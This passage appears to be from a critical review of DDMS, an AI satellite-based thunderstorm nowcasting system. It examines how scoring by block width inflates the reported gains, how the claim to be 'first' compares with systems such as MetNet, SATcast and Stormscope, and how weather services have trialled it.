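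The size of the difference therefore roughly indicates how far the scores fall. If it came entirely from a steady decline in the POD and in 1 − FAR over the 16 maps, the CSI would start at about 0.7 and end at about 0.15. The real score at four hours is probably higher, because some of the difference must come from differences between days, and forecasts of this kind usually lose most of their accuracy early and then decline more slowly. The CSI for the last map seems likely to be between 0.2 and 0.3, but this is an estimate from two rows of a table, and the curves in the preprint are better evidence.

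At a CSI of 0.25, a forecast with the right total amount of storm cloud would detect 40% of the actual storm cloud, and 60% of the cloud it predicted would be in the wrong place. That would still be far better than chance, because storms cover so little of the region, but most people would expect much more from a four-hour storm forecast described as "accurate".

### The margin depends on the competitor

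An earlier version of the preprint compared DDMS with pySTEPS and NowcastNet and reported that DDMS had a CSI 17% to 23% higher than the better of the two. The June 2025 revision added a comparison with PredRNN-v2, and the reported gains over that model at single pixels are only 2% to 7%.

The margin is smaller because PredRNN-v2 is harder to beat, not because DDMS got worse. If the two sets of figures are comparable, PredRNN-v2 beat both pySTEPS and NowcastNet by roughly 10% to 20%, even though it predates NowcastNet and was designed for general video. The earlier comparison left out PredRNN-v2, although it was already available.

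These percentages are all relative gains, meaning the increase divided by the baseline's score. If DDMS's score of 0.399 from June 2022 is typical, a gain of 2% to 7% would put PredRNN-v2 between 0.373 and 0.391, which is 0.01 to 0.03 lower on a scale from 0 to 1. For every 1,000 observed storm pixels, a 5% gain means about 18 more hits and 18 fewer false alarms, if both methods forecast the same storm area.

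DDMS uses weights to reduce the diffusion stage's influence late in the forecast, which raised its score by 4.7% in June 2022. If that gain is typical, DDMS without the weights would beat PredRNN-v2 at single pixels by about 2% in its best month and lose by about 3% in its worst. So the diffusion stage's advantage at this scale depends on the weights.

The preprint gives DDMS's single-pixel gains over PredRNN-v2 for seven of the eight test months but not for August 2023, possibly because PredRNN-v2 did as well or better that month. Winning seven months out of eight is decent evidence that DDMS is better, but weaker evidence that it is much better. If the two methods were equally good and the months were independent, DDMS would win at least seven months only about 3.5% of the time.

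| Source | Comparison | Block width | Reported gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 revision | PredRNN-v2 | 4 km (one pixel) | 2% to 7% |
| June 2025 revision | PredRNN-v2 | 16 km | 5% to 12% |
| HKUST, on the PNAS article | "existing systems", two to four hours ahead | 4 to 48 km | 3% to 16%, average 8.26% |
| HKUST, on the PNAS article | "existing systems" | 48 km | over 15% |

HKUST doesn't say which existing systems it compared DDMS with. They probably include PredRNN-v2, because the 3% at the lower end is much smaller than the earlier margins over the other methods. The university also doesn't state which block widths its range of 3% to 16% covers. The table applies the range to all widths from 4 to 48 kilometres, because the university gives it directly after saying that performance is stable across them. If that is correct, the "over 15%" in the headline of the announcement is close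 to the best result rather than a typical one. The Standard reported a more representative figure of about 8% for forecasts two to four hours ahead.

Averaging percentage gains also gives more weight to the hours when every method does badly, which are the hours in which HKUST reports its gains. For example, if a method raises the CSI by 3% where the baseline scores 0.40 and by 16% where it scores 0.15, the average gain is 9.5%, but the average score rises by only 6.5%, from 0.275 to 0.293. Such an average is also less precise than the two decimal places in 8.26% suggest.

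The improvement can also be expressed as extra lead time, which a forecaster might find more useful. If the baseline's CSI fell from 0.35 at two hours to 0.23 at four, it would lose 0.06 per hour. A gain of 8.26% on the midpoint, 0.29, is 0.024, so DDMS would reach the same accuracy about 24 minutes further ahead. The true figure depends on the slope of the team's CSI curves, but it is unlikely to be close to two hours.

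The claim that DDMS is the first AI system able to forecast thunderstorms four hours ahead is hard to accept, because PredRNN-v2 also produced forecasts for the full four hours in the team's own test, and its average single-pixel CSI came within a few percent of DDMS's. A standard of accuracy that DDMS meets and PredRNN-v2 doesn't would have to fall within that narrow gap or measure something other than single-pixel CSI. The scores for wider blocks are better evidence in DDMS's favor.

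### Why the margin grows in wider blocks

To compare maps at a larger scale, a program divides them into square blocks and counts hits, misses and false alarms by block instead of by pixel. In the usual method, a block counts as storm if any pixel inside it does. A forecast that puts a storm slightly in the wrong place then scores a hit if the observed storm falls in the same block.

For example, take a map with many square storms, each 20 kilometres wide and well apart from the others. The forecast has every storm at the right size but 12 kilometres too far east. The CSI depends heavily on the width of the blocks, even though the forecast stays the same:

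| Block width | CSI |
|---|---|
| 4 km | 0.25 |
| 8 km | 0.33 |
| 16 km | 0.45 |
| 48 km | 0.68 |

The score doesn't reach 1 even at 48 kilometres because some forecast storms are in a different block from the real ones. A forecast storm only 4 kilometres from the real one can produce a miss and a false alarm if a block boundary separates them. A forecast storm pixel and a real one in opposite corners of the same block count as a hit, although they are 62 kilometres apart.

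A second forecast of the same storms gets a quarter of them exactly right and leaves out the rest. Its CSI at single pixels is 0.25, the same as the first forecast's, but it stays at 0.25 in wider blocks because the storms it leaves out are missing at every scale. At 48 kilometres, the first forecast scores 2.7 times as high as the second.

DDMS's gains follow the same pattern, rising from 2% to 7% at 4 kilometres to 5% to 12% at 16 kilometres and over 15% at 48 kilometres. Blur tends to remove storms, as in the second forecast, and the diffusion stage restores them slightly out of place, as in the first. Yu and colleagues' rain scores also improved most over wide blocks.

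This is an advantage for some users, such as a national forecaster deciding which provinces need extra staff tonight or an airline planning routes around a storm cluster.

DDMS is much less useful for warning a particular town. A block 48 kilometres wide covers 2,304 square kilometres, about twice the land area of Hong Kong. A forecast could count as a hit even if it put the storm over the western New Territories and the real one was over the sea to the southeast.

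DDMS produces maps with a nominal resolution of 4 kilometres, but its accuracy is scored over 48-kilometre blocks. HKUST refers at one point to accuracy "at a resolution of 48 kilometers", which could suggest that the maps themselves are coarse. The Standard misreported the figure as "48 square kilometers", the area of a square only about 7 kilometres on each side. A gain of 15% over an area that small, only part of a city, would be a far more impressive result.

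Wider blocks also make it easier to score by luck. If storms cover 2% of pixels and a forecast marks 2% at random, its expected CSI is about 0.01. If the pixels are grouped into 48-kilometre blocks, and a block counts as storm when it contains at least one storm pixel, perhaps 30% of blocks would count. A forecast that marked 30% of the blocks at random would score about 0.18. A high CSI is therefore less impressive for wide blocks than for single pixels. The June 2025 revision also reports the Heidke skill score for June 2022, which corrects for agreement by chance, but it does so in the single-pixel results, where chance matters least.

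The widest blocks in that revision are 16 kilometres across. The 48-kilometre figure first appeared in the journal article and became the headline result. Reporting it is reasonable, since meteorologists often score forecasts at several scales. But the improvement shrinks to a few percent when the forecast has to put the storm in the right pixel, and "15% more accurate" alone doesn't show this.

### Two storms the team selected

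The team presents two cases in detail. The first is from South China on 16 June 2022, during a month when repeated heavy rain flooded parts of Guangdong and Guangxi. The second is from the Beijing-Tianjin-Hebei region on 29 July 2023, when the remains of Typhoon Doksuri brought extreme rain to northern China.

HKUST used the second case in its announcement. According to the university's caption, NowcastNet, PredRNN-v2 and pySTEPS all failed to give accurate forecasts four hours ahead, while DDMS did better. The caption gives no scores for the event, so readers have to judge the difference from the pictures.

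Unlike an average, maps of the forecasts show whether the predicted clouds look like real storm clusters, whether a line of storms stays a line, and whether a method fails by misplacing the storm or by losing it. This evidence is relevant for a system meant to reduce blur. A forecaster would want to look at many such maps before relying on any one of them.

Two selected cases can't show how often DDMS does better than other methods. A forecast every six hours for 246 days gives 984 chances to compare two methods. If the methods were equally good and the difference between their CSIs had a standard deviation of 0.05, one would beat the other by about 0.16 in its most favourable case just by luck, and that difference would look decisive on a map. DDMS has a real but modest average lead in the monthly scores, so a case where it succeeds and every other method fails probably isn't typical.

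DDMS uses random noise, so each map is also only one of many it could have produced. The team could show whether the selected pictures are typical by publishing ten runs of each case side by side.

The Beijing case is also an unusual test of thunderstorm forecasting. A decaying typhoon spans hundreds of kilometres and carries moist air in the same direction for days, and in July 2023 the mountains west of Beijing forced that air upward. The individual storm cells were short-lived, but the conditions that produced them lasted much longer than four hours. Forecasters have far less evidence to work from when an isolated afternoon thunderstorm forms over flat land. Numerical weather models also predict the path of a typhoon's remains fairly well, so it matters particularly here that the comparison did not include a numerical forecast.

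### What the test leaves out

HKUST says that DDMS performs stably "throughout different seasons", and Meteorological Technology International repeated the claim. But the test the university describes covered only May to August, which it calls spring and summer, though only May is in spring.

Storms in the rest of the year can look quite different, and the May-to-August scores don't show how well DDMS forecasts them. Guangdong gets violent squall lines (long, fast-moving rows of thunderstorms) in March and April. In winter, cloud tops are generally lower and warmer, and cold ground is harder to tell from cloud. HKUST's announcement mentions recent floods in southern Thailand, where the Gulf coast is usually wettest in November and December. DDMS may work well in all these conditions, since its training images cover 2018 to 2021.

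The baselines include no numerical model. According to the preprint's abstract, AI methods for forecasting convection have surpassed numerical prediction, but the team didn't test whether DDMS has. This matters most at three and four hours, when numerical models have begun to catch up with extrapolation. HKUST also invites the comparison in its announcement by introducing DDMS as an answer to the weaknesses of numerical prediction. A fair test would compare each DDMS forecast with the numerical forecast a weather service already has at that time, which may be several hours old.

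The scores also don't measure how well DDMS forecasts rain. If heavy rain fell beneath only a tenth of the convective cloud at any moment, a perfect map of that cloud would have a FAR of 0.9 as a warning of heavy rain. HKUST says its model can predict Black Rainstorms, Hong Kong's highest category of rain warning, which involves more than 70 millimetres of rain in an hour. The CSI doesn't show how many of those warnings DDMS would have got right. The team could find out by comparing its maps with hourly measurements from the many rain gauges in Hong Kong and Guangdong.

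The reported scores also do not separate small storms from large ones. The CSI counts pixels, so a cluster 300 kilometres across counts as much as 225 storms each 20 kilometres across. On a day with one large cluster, DDMS could miss nearly all of the small storms and still get a good score. The announcement, however, emphasizes small-scale, rapidly evolving storms. Separate scores would show whether the accuracy extends to the small ones.

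The published scores combine storms that already existed when DDMS made the forecast with storms that formed afterwards. The most important missing result is a separate score for the new storms, because early detection by satellite should help most with those.

The POD of 0.506 could come from a system that mostly follows storms a forecaster can already see, or from one that also predicts many new storms. If 70% of the observed storm pixels belonged to existing storms, a system that detected 65% of those pixels and only 17% of the pixels in new storms would have a POD of about 0.51. A system that detected 55% of the pixels in existing storms and 40% of those in new ones would have about the same POD, but it would give people more warning of storms that haven't started.

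Chen and colleagues scored forecasts of new and existing storm cores separately in their radar and satellite test, and the forecasts of new cores scored far lower. The DDMS team could make a similar comparison without running new forecasts, by tracing each observed storm back to the last input image and checking whether convective cloud was already there. The result would be easy to interpret because the persistence and extrapolation baselines should detect almost none of the new storms except by accident.

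## How other forecasting systems compare

The DDMS team compared its system with four methods that it ran itself. In January 2026, HKUST claimed to have the world's first AI system able to forecast thunderstorms four hours ahead. The comparison can't settle that claim, which depends on what other teams had already built. By the time of the claim, several other teams had published AI forecasts of rain or cloud for four hours ahead or longer.

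In the body of its announcement, HKUST claims a first for forecasting "thunderstorm development". In the headline, it makes the much bigger claim of a first for "Severe Thunderstorms and Rainfall".

### AI rain forecasts were already past four hours

DDMS forecasts cloud rather than rainfall. Another AI system was already forecasting rain much more than four hours ahead before the DDMS preprint appeared in April 2024.

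In 2021, Ravuri and colleagues' radar system, DGMR, forecast rain 90 minutes ahead, and more than 50 meteorologists ranked it first of three methods in 89% of cases. NowcastNet, which also uses radar, later reached three hours. Google's MetNet series went further still. Chen, Zhong and colleagues, in *Skillful Short-Term Forecasting of Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model*, credit MetNet-3, from 2023, with skilful forecasts up to 24 hours ahead. (This is a different team from the Chen and colleagues who tested MAG-Net.)

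*An Operational Deep Learning System for Satellite-Based High-Resolution Global Nowcasting* (Agrawal, Hassen and colleagues, 2025) describes Global MetNet, a later version of MetNet that also covers the DDMS region. It forecasts the rate of rainfall at 15-minute intervals for the next 12 hours on a grid of about 5 kilometres. It uses images from seven geostationary satellites, including the Japanese and Korean ones over East Asia, and about 100 fields from HRES, the global weather model of the European Centre for Medium-Range Weather Forecasts. Google was already using it in Google Search for millions of people when the paper came out in October 2025, two months before the DDMS journal article.

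To forecast rain from images of cloud tops, a network needs training examples that include measured rain. Google's team took its main examples from a radar on a low-orbit satellite. The satellite passes over a given place only about every two and a half days, which is far too infrequent for forecasting but enough for training, where the network only has to learn which patterns of cloud and weather lead to which rates of rain. DDMS cannot forecast rainfall amounts, partly because of the limits of satellites and partly because its team trained it without rain measurements.

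Global MetNet also avoids the long chain of steps in the DDMS predictor. It takes the lead time as an input and calculates the map for that moment directly. For each location, it gives probabilities for a range of rain rates.

In a test covering June 2023 to May 2024, Global MetNet's critical success index (CSI) for rain of at least 0.2 millimetres an hour was about 0.18 higher than that of HRES in the first hour. HRES forecasts take about six hours to reach users, so the test compared a one-hour forecast from Global MetNet with a seven-hour forecast from HRES. The DDMS team made no such comparison. Google's team also highlighted a storm system that developed over West Africa on 24 April 2024. HRES missed nearly all of it, while Global MetNet forecast its position and strength well over the next seven hours.

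Extreme rain is harder to forecast. When Cyclone Remal crossed the Bay of Bengal in May 2024, Global MetNet wrongly forecast heavy rain in the gaps between the rain bands. Agrawal and colleagues accept this bias because a missed flood can do more harm than a false alarm. The heaviest rate in their test is 25 millimetres an hour, about a third of the rate in a Hong Kong Black Rainstorm. The MetNet series means HKUST can't claim to be first with rain, but it doesn't show that anyone can forecast a Black Rainstorm four hours ahead.

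### Forecasts of the satellite image

Other teams forecast brightness temperature, as the first two stages of DDMS do, and several of them go well beyond four hours.

*DaYu* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) describes a network of the same name that forecasts the next 12 hours in half-hourly steps from two images taken half an hour apart by Japan's Himawari satellite. Each image has eight infrared bands and covers more than seven times the area of a DDMS map. The network is built around a transformer, a design that lets distant parts of an image influence each other. Across 2023, the correlation between forecast and observed temperatures stayed above 0.9 for three hours, above 0.8 for six and above 0.7 for twelve.

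Wei and colleagues trained DaYu to minimise squared error, which should make its images blur. Chen and colleagues judge that the images become too smooth after three hours, especially in the structure of typhoons. They seem to have based this on DaYu's published images, since they didn't run it in their own test. But Wei and colleagues themselves claim accuracy for a typhoon's structure and eye only in the first two hours.

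SATcast, Chen and colleagues' system, is an awkward case for HKUST because the university's own researchers led the work. They posted the preprint, *Skillful Nowcasting of Convective Clouds With a Cascade Diffusion Model*, in February 2025, eleven months before the DDMS announcement. SATcast uses the same satellite and infrared band as DDMS and covers about 29 million square kilometres. Its inputs are eight hourly satellite images and forecasts from the AI weather model FuXi of 13 quantities, such as wind, humidity and pressure.

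A diffusion model then generates four hourly images at a time. A second version, fine-tuned for hours five to eight, takes over after the fourth hour. The system reaches 24 hours by repeatedly using its own images as input.

Chen and colleagues tested SATcast on 512 sequences from September to December 2022. Its fractions skill score, which gives partial credit for near misses, stayed above 0.7 for the full 24 hours for cloud colder than 235 K, and above 0.5 for cloud colder than 210 K, the limit the DDMS team uses. But to save computing, Chen's team reduced the images to cells about 28 kilometres wide. Each cell covers more than 40 DDMS pixels, so an ordinary thunderstorm may not show up.

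The diffusion model from the Scripps Institution of Oceanography has the same 15-minute time step as DDMS. Afzali Gorooh and colleagues used six hours of infrared images from a European satellite over the Indian Ocean to forecast the next six. Their network is a 3D U-Net, whose filters span several frames as well as neighbouring pixels. In a test from July to September 2022, it outperformed extrapolation and two conventional networks, most clearly for about the first two hours.

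Stormscope, from the chip company NVIDIA, forecasts both cloud and radar echoes over the United States. *Learning Accurate Storm-Scale Evolution from Observations* (Pathak, Abbas and colleagues, 2026) describes the system and came out on 26 January, two days before HKUST's briefing. One diffusion model forecasts images in eight satellite bands. A second uses those forecasts, along with past radar images, to forecast the echoes. The satellite model doesn't depend on the radar model, so it can also run where there is no radar.

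One version of Stormscope covers the first two hours, using only observations and producing a map every 10 minutes. Another reaches 12 hours in hourly steps, with some help from a weather model. The team compared the second version with HRRR, the high-resolution numerical model that American forecasters use for storms, on 360 forecasts from across 2024. A single Stormscope forecast of radar echoes was more accurate than HRRR for the first three or four hours and about as accurate at five or six. This is good evidence that a system learning mainly from satellite and radar images can beat a numerical storm model at DDMS's lead times, though the United States has far better radar coverage than most of the DDMS region.

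### Why the lead times can't be ranked

| System | Quantity forecast | Longest lead time | Measure of success |
|---|---|---|---|
| DDMS | Outlines of convective cloud | 4 hours | Higher CSI than four baselines |
| DaYu | Temperature in eight infrared bands | 12 hours | Correlation above 0.7 |
| SATcast | Temperature in one infrared band | 24 hours | Fractions skill score above 0.5 |
| Scripps model | Infrared temperature | 6 hours | Lower error than three baselines |
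| Stormscope | Images in eight satellite bands, and radar echoes | 12 hours | Fractions skill score compared with HRRR |
| Global MetNet | Rate of rainfall | 12 hours | Higher CSI than HRES and HRRR |

SATcast has the longest lead time of these systems and DDMS the shortest. Lead time is a poor guide to which one forecasts storms best, though, because some quantities are harder to forecast than others. Much of an infrared image changes slowly, so a temperature forecast can score well by getting the sea, the clear sky and the broad sheets of cloud right. The outline of a storm depends on a small share of very cold pixels, and the rate of rainfall also depends on what happens beneath the cloud tops those pixels show.

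Each team also sets its own threshold for skill. DaYu's is a correlation of 0.7 across the area from 60°N to 60°S, which is low for a forecast of thunderstorms. Some of the contrast in an image of that area is the same every day, because the tropics are warmer than the higher latitudes. If that fixed pattern accounted for half of the variation, a forecast that showed only the pattern and no weather would have a correlation of √0.5, or 0.71, and would count as skilful. DaYu does much more than this. In a smaller area around Typhoon Bolaven, its correlation was still 0.83 after 12 hours, although the typical error had grown to about 9 K.

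SATcast's bar is a fractions skill score (FSS) of 0.5. To calculate it, a program looks at the 3 × 3 block around every cell and compares the share of storm cells in the forecast, f, with the share in the observation, o:

FSS = 1 − Σ(f − o)² / Σ(f² + o²)

For example, a forecast might place a storm that fills one grid cell one cell too far east, which is about 25 kilometres over southern China. The CSI is 0 because the forecast and real storms don't overlap. For the FSS, each storm falls inside nine blocks. Six blocks contain both storms, three contain only the forecast storm and three contain only the real one. The score is 1 − 6/18, or 0.67, which is well above the threshold.

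Lead times from different papers aren't comparable, even when both systems are tested against the same model. Pathak and colleagues found that Stormscope's clear lead over HRRR ended after three or four hours, while Agrawal and colleagues found that Google's Global MetNet beat HRRR over the same country for all 12 hours. The tests differ as well as the systems. Agrawal and colleagues allow for the time HRRR takes to run, while Pathak and colleagues compare forecasts with the same starting time. Agrawal and colleagues also chose the probability at which a forecast counts as rain to get the best CSI, their main score. They made that choice on data from before the test period, which avoids the doubt about how the DDMS team chose its weights. When they compared Global MetNet with HRRR on the FSS instead, HRRR did better in neighbourhoods about 110 kilometres wide.

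Google and the DDMS team measure lead time from different starting points. Google counts from the moment of the forecast, but Global MetNet's satellite images are already about an hour old when the network receives them. Its four-hour forecast therefore describes the weather about five hours after the newest image. The DDMS team counts from the last image. Receiving that image and running the model take up part of the four hours, so people would get somewhat less than four hours' notice.

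### What DDMS may have done first

*Four-hour thunderstorm nowcasting using deep diffusion models of satellite* bases its case for DDMS on the combination of twice the lead time of earlier AI forecasts of convection from satellite images, coverage of a very large region, and frequent, detailed maps.

The fair date to use for DDMS is that of its preprint, when other researchers could first read about it. The preprint came out seven months before DaYu and ten months before SATcast. Neither system has DDMS's full combination of features. DaYu doesn't identify storms and produces an image only every half hour, while SATcast's forecasts are hourly, much coarser and dependent on a weather model. MetNet-3 came out before DDMS, but it forecasts rain.

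DDMS may well be the first published AI system built to map convective cloud four hours ahead, from satellite images alone, over so large a region and in such detail. The most valuable part of this achievement is that it uses only satellite images, because many places have no radar. The detail is worth less than it seems, because at single pixels DDMS is only moderately accurate and only a few percent ahead of PredRNN-v2.

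HKUST is not alone in stretching a claim to be first. In their preprint, the SATcast team claimed the first accurate forecasts of satellite images beyond eight hours, although they had cited DaYu's 12-hour forecasts a few pages earlier. Their claim, like HKUST's, depends on what "accurately" means. Wei and colleagues understate what DDMS can do when they write that it can forecast four hours ahead only for small areas. Its developers trained it on small squares, but the finished maps cover larger areas. Pathak and colleagues are more careful. They note that they didn't compare Stormscope with DGMR or NowcastNet, so they don't claim it makes the best radar forecasts for the first two hours.

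### One band or many

DDMS and SATcast use one infrared band, while DaYu and Stormscope use eight and Global MetNet uses 17. The physical argument for more bands is strong. Water vapour absorbs three of Stormscope's eight bands to different degrees, so together they show moisture at different heights where the sky is clear, and DDMS gets almost none of this information from its one band.

DaYu's results also suggest that DDMS uses one of the bands that are harder to forecast. Wei and colleagues found that the band at 11.2 micrometres, close to the one DDMS uses, was the hardest to forecast, and a water-vapour band at 6.9 micrometres was the easiest. The 11.2-micrometre band shows low cloud and the ground, which both change quickly, while the water-vapour band mostly shows moisture and cloud higher up, which change more slowly.

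None of these teams has published a test that removes bands one at a time to show how much each contributes. The best evidence so far is the MAG-Net experiment, in which extra bands helped only a little, though that system also used radar. Chase and colleagues, whose models use a single infrared band from American satellite data, recommend adding the other thermal bands, a terrain map and the height of the sun, but warn that more bands would add to an already heavy computing load.

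Stormscope also uses visible bands, which go dark at night. Its inputs include the sun's angle, which lets it distinguish night from a dark, cloudless scene.

### Satellite alone or with a weather model

Chen and colleagues ran the most direct test of how long a system can rely on satellite images alone. They trained a version of SATcast without FuXi's forecasts, which did well for three hours and then got worse quickly. A version with FuXi's forecasts but no satellite images was poor in the first few hours but steady after that, and by 12 hours it was close to some of the versions that used both.

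A second test in the SATcast preprint supports this. The team shuffled one kind of input between examples, so that it no longer matched the weather, and measured how much the error grew. For the first three hours, shuffling the satellite images increased the error far more than shuffling FuXi's fields. The difference shrank with lead time, and by eight hours FuXi's fields mattered more.

NVIDIA's team settled on a similar division from experience, using only observations for forecasts up to two hours ahead and a weather model beyond that. DaYu and the Scripps model forecast further ahead from satellite images alone, but DaYu's images lose detail after two or three hours, and the Scripps model's advantage is strongest up to about two. In each case, the images seem to provide most of the useful information for the first two or three hours, so a weather model should begin to help in the last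 hour of a DDMS forecast. The exact point could be different for DDMS because SATcast uses hourly images and very large cells. A system that works in more detail may get more useful information from the images, or the images may stop being useful sooner, since small storms are less predictable.

Forecasts from a weather model arrive late, and a system that depends on them stops working properly when they are unavailable. Late forecasts can still be useful because large-scale winds and moisture change more slowly than a thunderstorm does. FuXi's forecasts help SATcast even though new ones start only every 12 hours.

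The Stormscope team deliberately limited its models' dependence on weather-model data. The satellite model receives a single field from the American global weather model, the height at which the air pressure falls to 500 hectopascals. This height is usually around 5.5 kilometres, and its slopes show the winds that steer storms. The radar model also receives one field, a coarse forecast of radar echoes. Adding that field improved the forecasts slightly, and Pathak and colleagues expect that more fields would improve them further. A version of DDMS with one or two such inputs would be easier to test than most of the alternatives, although each training run would still take 30 days.

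### One forecast or an ensemble

SATcast issues a single forecast, as DDMS does. Chen and colleagues defend this by noting that different random noise gives very similar forecasts, apart from the positions of some small storms in the tropics. That is a large exception for a storm forecast. They attribute the similarity partly to classifier-free guidance, which makes the model follow its inputs more closely. This guidance reduces variety among the forecasts, so their agreement doesn't prove that the weather was predictable.

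Stormscope can produce different forecasts from the same observations, so a single forecast can leave out much of what might happen. Pathak and colleagues ran it three times from one set of observations over the central United States on 15 May 2024. By the sixth hour, only one run had gathered scattered storms into a large cluster, as actually happened.

Running a model many times can still produce poor probabilities. Stormscope, with 24 runs per forecast, was overconfident. Strong echoes appeared less often than the share of runs predicting them would suggest. A weather service could correct for this using past cases, but it would first need an ensemble of runs.

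Averaging an ensemble of forecasts can bring back the blur that diffusion is meant to remove. In Chase and colleagues' comparison, the average of ten residual-diffusion forecasts had the lowest error, and a single residual-diffusion forecast had the second lowest. But in a case over the Andes, single forecasts showed a distinct cold storm, while the averages showed only a vague patch of cooler cloud. Counting how many forecasts put a storm over each place avoids this blurring.

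Computing time is the main obstacle. Chase and colleagues needed about 10 minutes to produce ten three-hour forecasts for one small square. They also tried latent diffusion, in which the model works on a compressed version of the image, and it took about one minute. But their compression program came from software trained on ordinary pictures, and by the third hour the forecasts were more than 6 K too cold. An error that large would make a system like DDMS classify ordinary high cloud at 215 K as a storm.

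Global MetNet is fast because it gives probabilities without an ensemble, but its separate probabilities for each place don't show how likely two places are to get heavy rain together. If two neighbouring towns each have a 40% chance of heavy rain, the chance that at least one of them gets it could be 40%, if the same storm would hit both, or 80%, if it would hit only one. A fire service covering both towns needs to know which figure applies, and can estimate this from a set of complete storm maps.

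## Tests and use by weather services

The China Meteorological Administration and the Hong Kong Observatory were already testing DDMS when HKUST presented it on 28 January 2026. According to Wu, the Observatory and the HKUST team planned to combine DDMS with radar-based forecasting. The team estimated that integrating it into the Observatory's operational system would take at least several months, The Standard reported, and hoped to improve the model with the Observatory's data before the summer.

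The two institutions took longer to put an earlier system into use. They developed TrajGRU, a network that forecasts rain from radar images, in 2017. The Observatory began running it in real time in 2020, according to *Developments and Prospects of Artificial Intelligence in Rainfall Nowcasting* (2026), an article by Lee, Leung and Wong on the Observatory's website.

### The summer of 2026

In June, Wu said both services were still testing DDMS. In mid-August, Phoenix TV's *极端天气可提前四小时预警* (2026) repeated the January announcement and mentioned no use in real warnings. It also overstated the gain, saying that DDMS gives warnings four hours earlier than traditional forecasts. DDMS forecasts four hours ahead in total, which is one to three hours further than Hong Kong's local rain forecasts, which already reach one to three hours.

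The Observatory's public notices gave short lead times. On the morning of 15 July, it told people to expect heavy rain in parts of the city within one to two hours because thunderstorms were approaching from the southwest, the newspaper Wen Wei Po reported. A notice on 26 August covered the next two to three hours, according to Hong Kong Commercial Daily. Such notices don't list the tools used, so forecasters may have consulted DDMS alongside their other tools. Neither service appears to have published results from its trial, so outsiders can't tell whether the model helped.

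A different AI model, which is easy to confuse with DDMS, forecasts sudden strengthening of typhoons. Du (2026), in *China launches first operational 24-hour typhoon rapid intensification forecast model*, reported in June that the National Meteorological Center and the Observatory were testing that model in operational use. Its progress is not evidence about DDMS.

### Is the October 2026 model DDMS?

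On 29 October 2026 the China Meteorological Administration released two AI models at a conference in Changsha for users of its Fengyun satellites. One describes typhoons in words. The other, a severe-convection nowcasting model, uses the past two hours of FengYun-4 images to forecast how the images will change and to identify areas of potential severe convection up to four hours ahead, according to Xinhua's *China unveils first Fengyun satellite AI models for extreme weather* (2026).

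The convection model is very probably DDMS or a direct successor. The best evidence comes from China Daily's *AI models for extreme weather forecasts built* (2026), which says PNAS published a study on the model in 2025. The DDMS article came out in PNAS in December of that year.

Gao (2026), in *风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布*, describes the model's core innovation as splitting the change in cloud images into the overall movement of large systems and the local growth and decay of small ones. This is also similar to how DDMS divides the work between the predictor and the diffusion stage. Science and Technology Daily's *首批风云气象卫星极端天气AI模型发布* (2026) adds that the organisers introduced a research team of 49 people from 12 institutions, including the Harbin Institute of Technology (Shenzhen) and the National Satellite Meteorological Center. Both institutions worked on DDMS, but the newspaper says only that the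 team will do future research, not that it built this model.

Some doubt remains, because the October coverage doesn't mention the name DDMS or HKUST, and China Daily made the link to PNAS itself rather than quoting the administration. The administration may also have retrained the network. DDMS was trained on images from FengYun-4A, one satellite in the FengYun-4 series, and that satellite has since moved to a different position.

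The coverage gives no accuracy figures for the convection model. Han Bowei, an engineer at the satellite center, told China Daily that it can predict the occurrence, development and intensity of severe convective weather four hours in advance. He also said that all of the two models' conclusions are based on satellite observations and can be verified. Verification is more useful for the typhoon model, which displays the images behind each statement so that forecasters can check it immediately. With the convection model, forecasters have to wait four hours to check the last forecast image, and by then they have already decided whether to issue a warning.

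The most recent accuracy figure is therefore still the one for DDMS. Wu wrote in June that DDMS was 15% more accurate at the 48-kilometre scale than a baseline of 30% to 40%. If that is a relative gain in CSI, as the earlier announcement suggests, DDMS has a CSI of roughly 0.35 to 0.46 at that scale.

It is also unclear who uses the October model. China Daily reports that forecasters used the typhoon model to monitor Typhoon Surigae but gives no such example for the convection model. Xinhua reports that Fengyun data are open to 141 countries and regions, and Global Times' *China unveils AI models to assist Fengyun meteorological satellites* (2026) reports that the satellites' data and products have about 2,700 users. Those figures measure access to satellite data, which a country can have without receiving storm forecasts.

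Han described the two models as the first in a planned series that will also cover rainstorms, sandstorms, heavy fog and cold waves. Covering rainstorms separately makes sense if the convection model forecasts only cloud.

### What the Observatory already runs

DDMS would join several other forecasting tools in Hong Kong. The oldest is SWIRLS, which the Observatory has used since 1999. It extrapolates from two radar images taken six minutes apart, and Lee and colleagues say it performs reasonably well for one to two hours.

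The Observatory now also runs six AI models that forecast rain from radar. The first, TrajGRU, was trained on seven years of Hong Kong radar images. For later ones, the Observatory worked with universities or retrained other researchers' published designs on its own radar data. A new model therefore has to improve on these six as well as on extrapolation, and the DDMS team's published tests don't compare DDMS with them.

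For forecasts several days ahead, the Observatory's public Earth Weather page shows results from global AI models, including FengWu, Pangu and the European AIFS, all three of which predicted several simultaneous typhoons, according to Hong Kong China News Agency's *香港天文台AI預測下周或有“四旋共舞”* (2026). The Standard's *HKO says AI helps predict rain band development* reported that, in August 2025, the Observatory said AI had forecast a rain band along the Guangdong coast about a week early but could not yet accurately predict extreme downpours.

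At the end of 2025, the Observatory launched two further AI models, which forecast severe convection from satellite images up to eight hours ahead. One uses Earthformer, a transformer network, and the other combines a recurrent network with adversarial training. The Observatory publishes their forecasts on a website for weather and flood services in the Asia-Pacific region. In 2018, the World Meteorological Organization made the Observatory a regional centre for nowcasting, one of three in the world. Its role is to train and support services in Southeast Asia.

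One of the two services testing DDMS was already offering its neighbours eight-hour forecasts online when HKUST announced DDMS as the world's first AI system able to forecast thunderstorms four hours ahead. Lee and colleagues claim that these were the first eight-hour AI forecasts of severe convection supplied to the region's weather services. They give no accuracy figures, so their forecasts cannot yet be compared with those from DDMS.

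### Turning cloud images into radar echoes

DDMS learns to predict the temperature of cloud tops, while the Observatory's two satellite models learn to predict radar echoes, including over the sea, where there were no radar measurements.

To get those echoes, the Observatory first trained a separate machine-learning program to estimate from satellite images how strong an echo radar would measure at a given place. The program learned from past satellite images, with the actual radar measurements as the correct answers. Once trained, it needs only the satellite images, so it can estimate echoes far out over the South China Sea. The Observatory calls these estimates "satellite derived radar reflectivity" and used maps of them as the training targets for the two forecasting models.

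The conversion uses several visible and infrared bands, which helps to separate storms from thin or old cloud that looks equally cold in a single band. But two storms that look the same in every band get the same estimate, even if they have echo strengths of 40 and 50 dBZ. The visible bands are also dark at night. Because the forecasting models learn from these estimates, they also learn the conversion's errors.

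Even so, this seems a better starting point for estimating rain than cloud-top temperature alone. The DDMS team could try the same conversion on its own forecast images, though their single infrared band would give the program less information.

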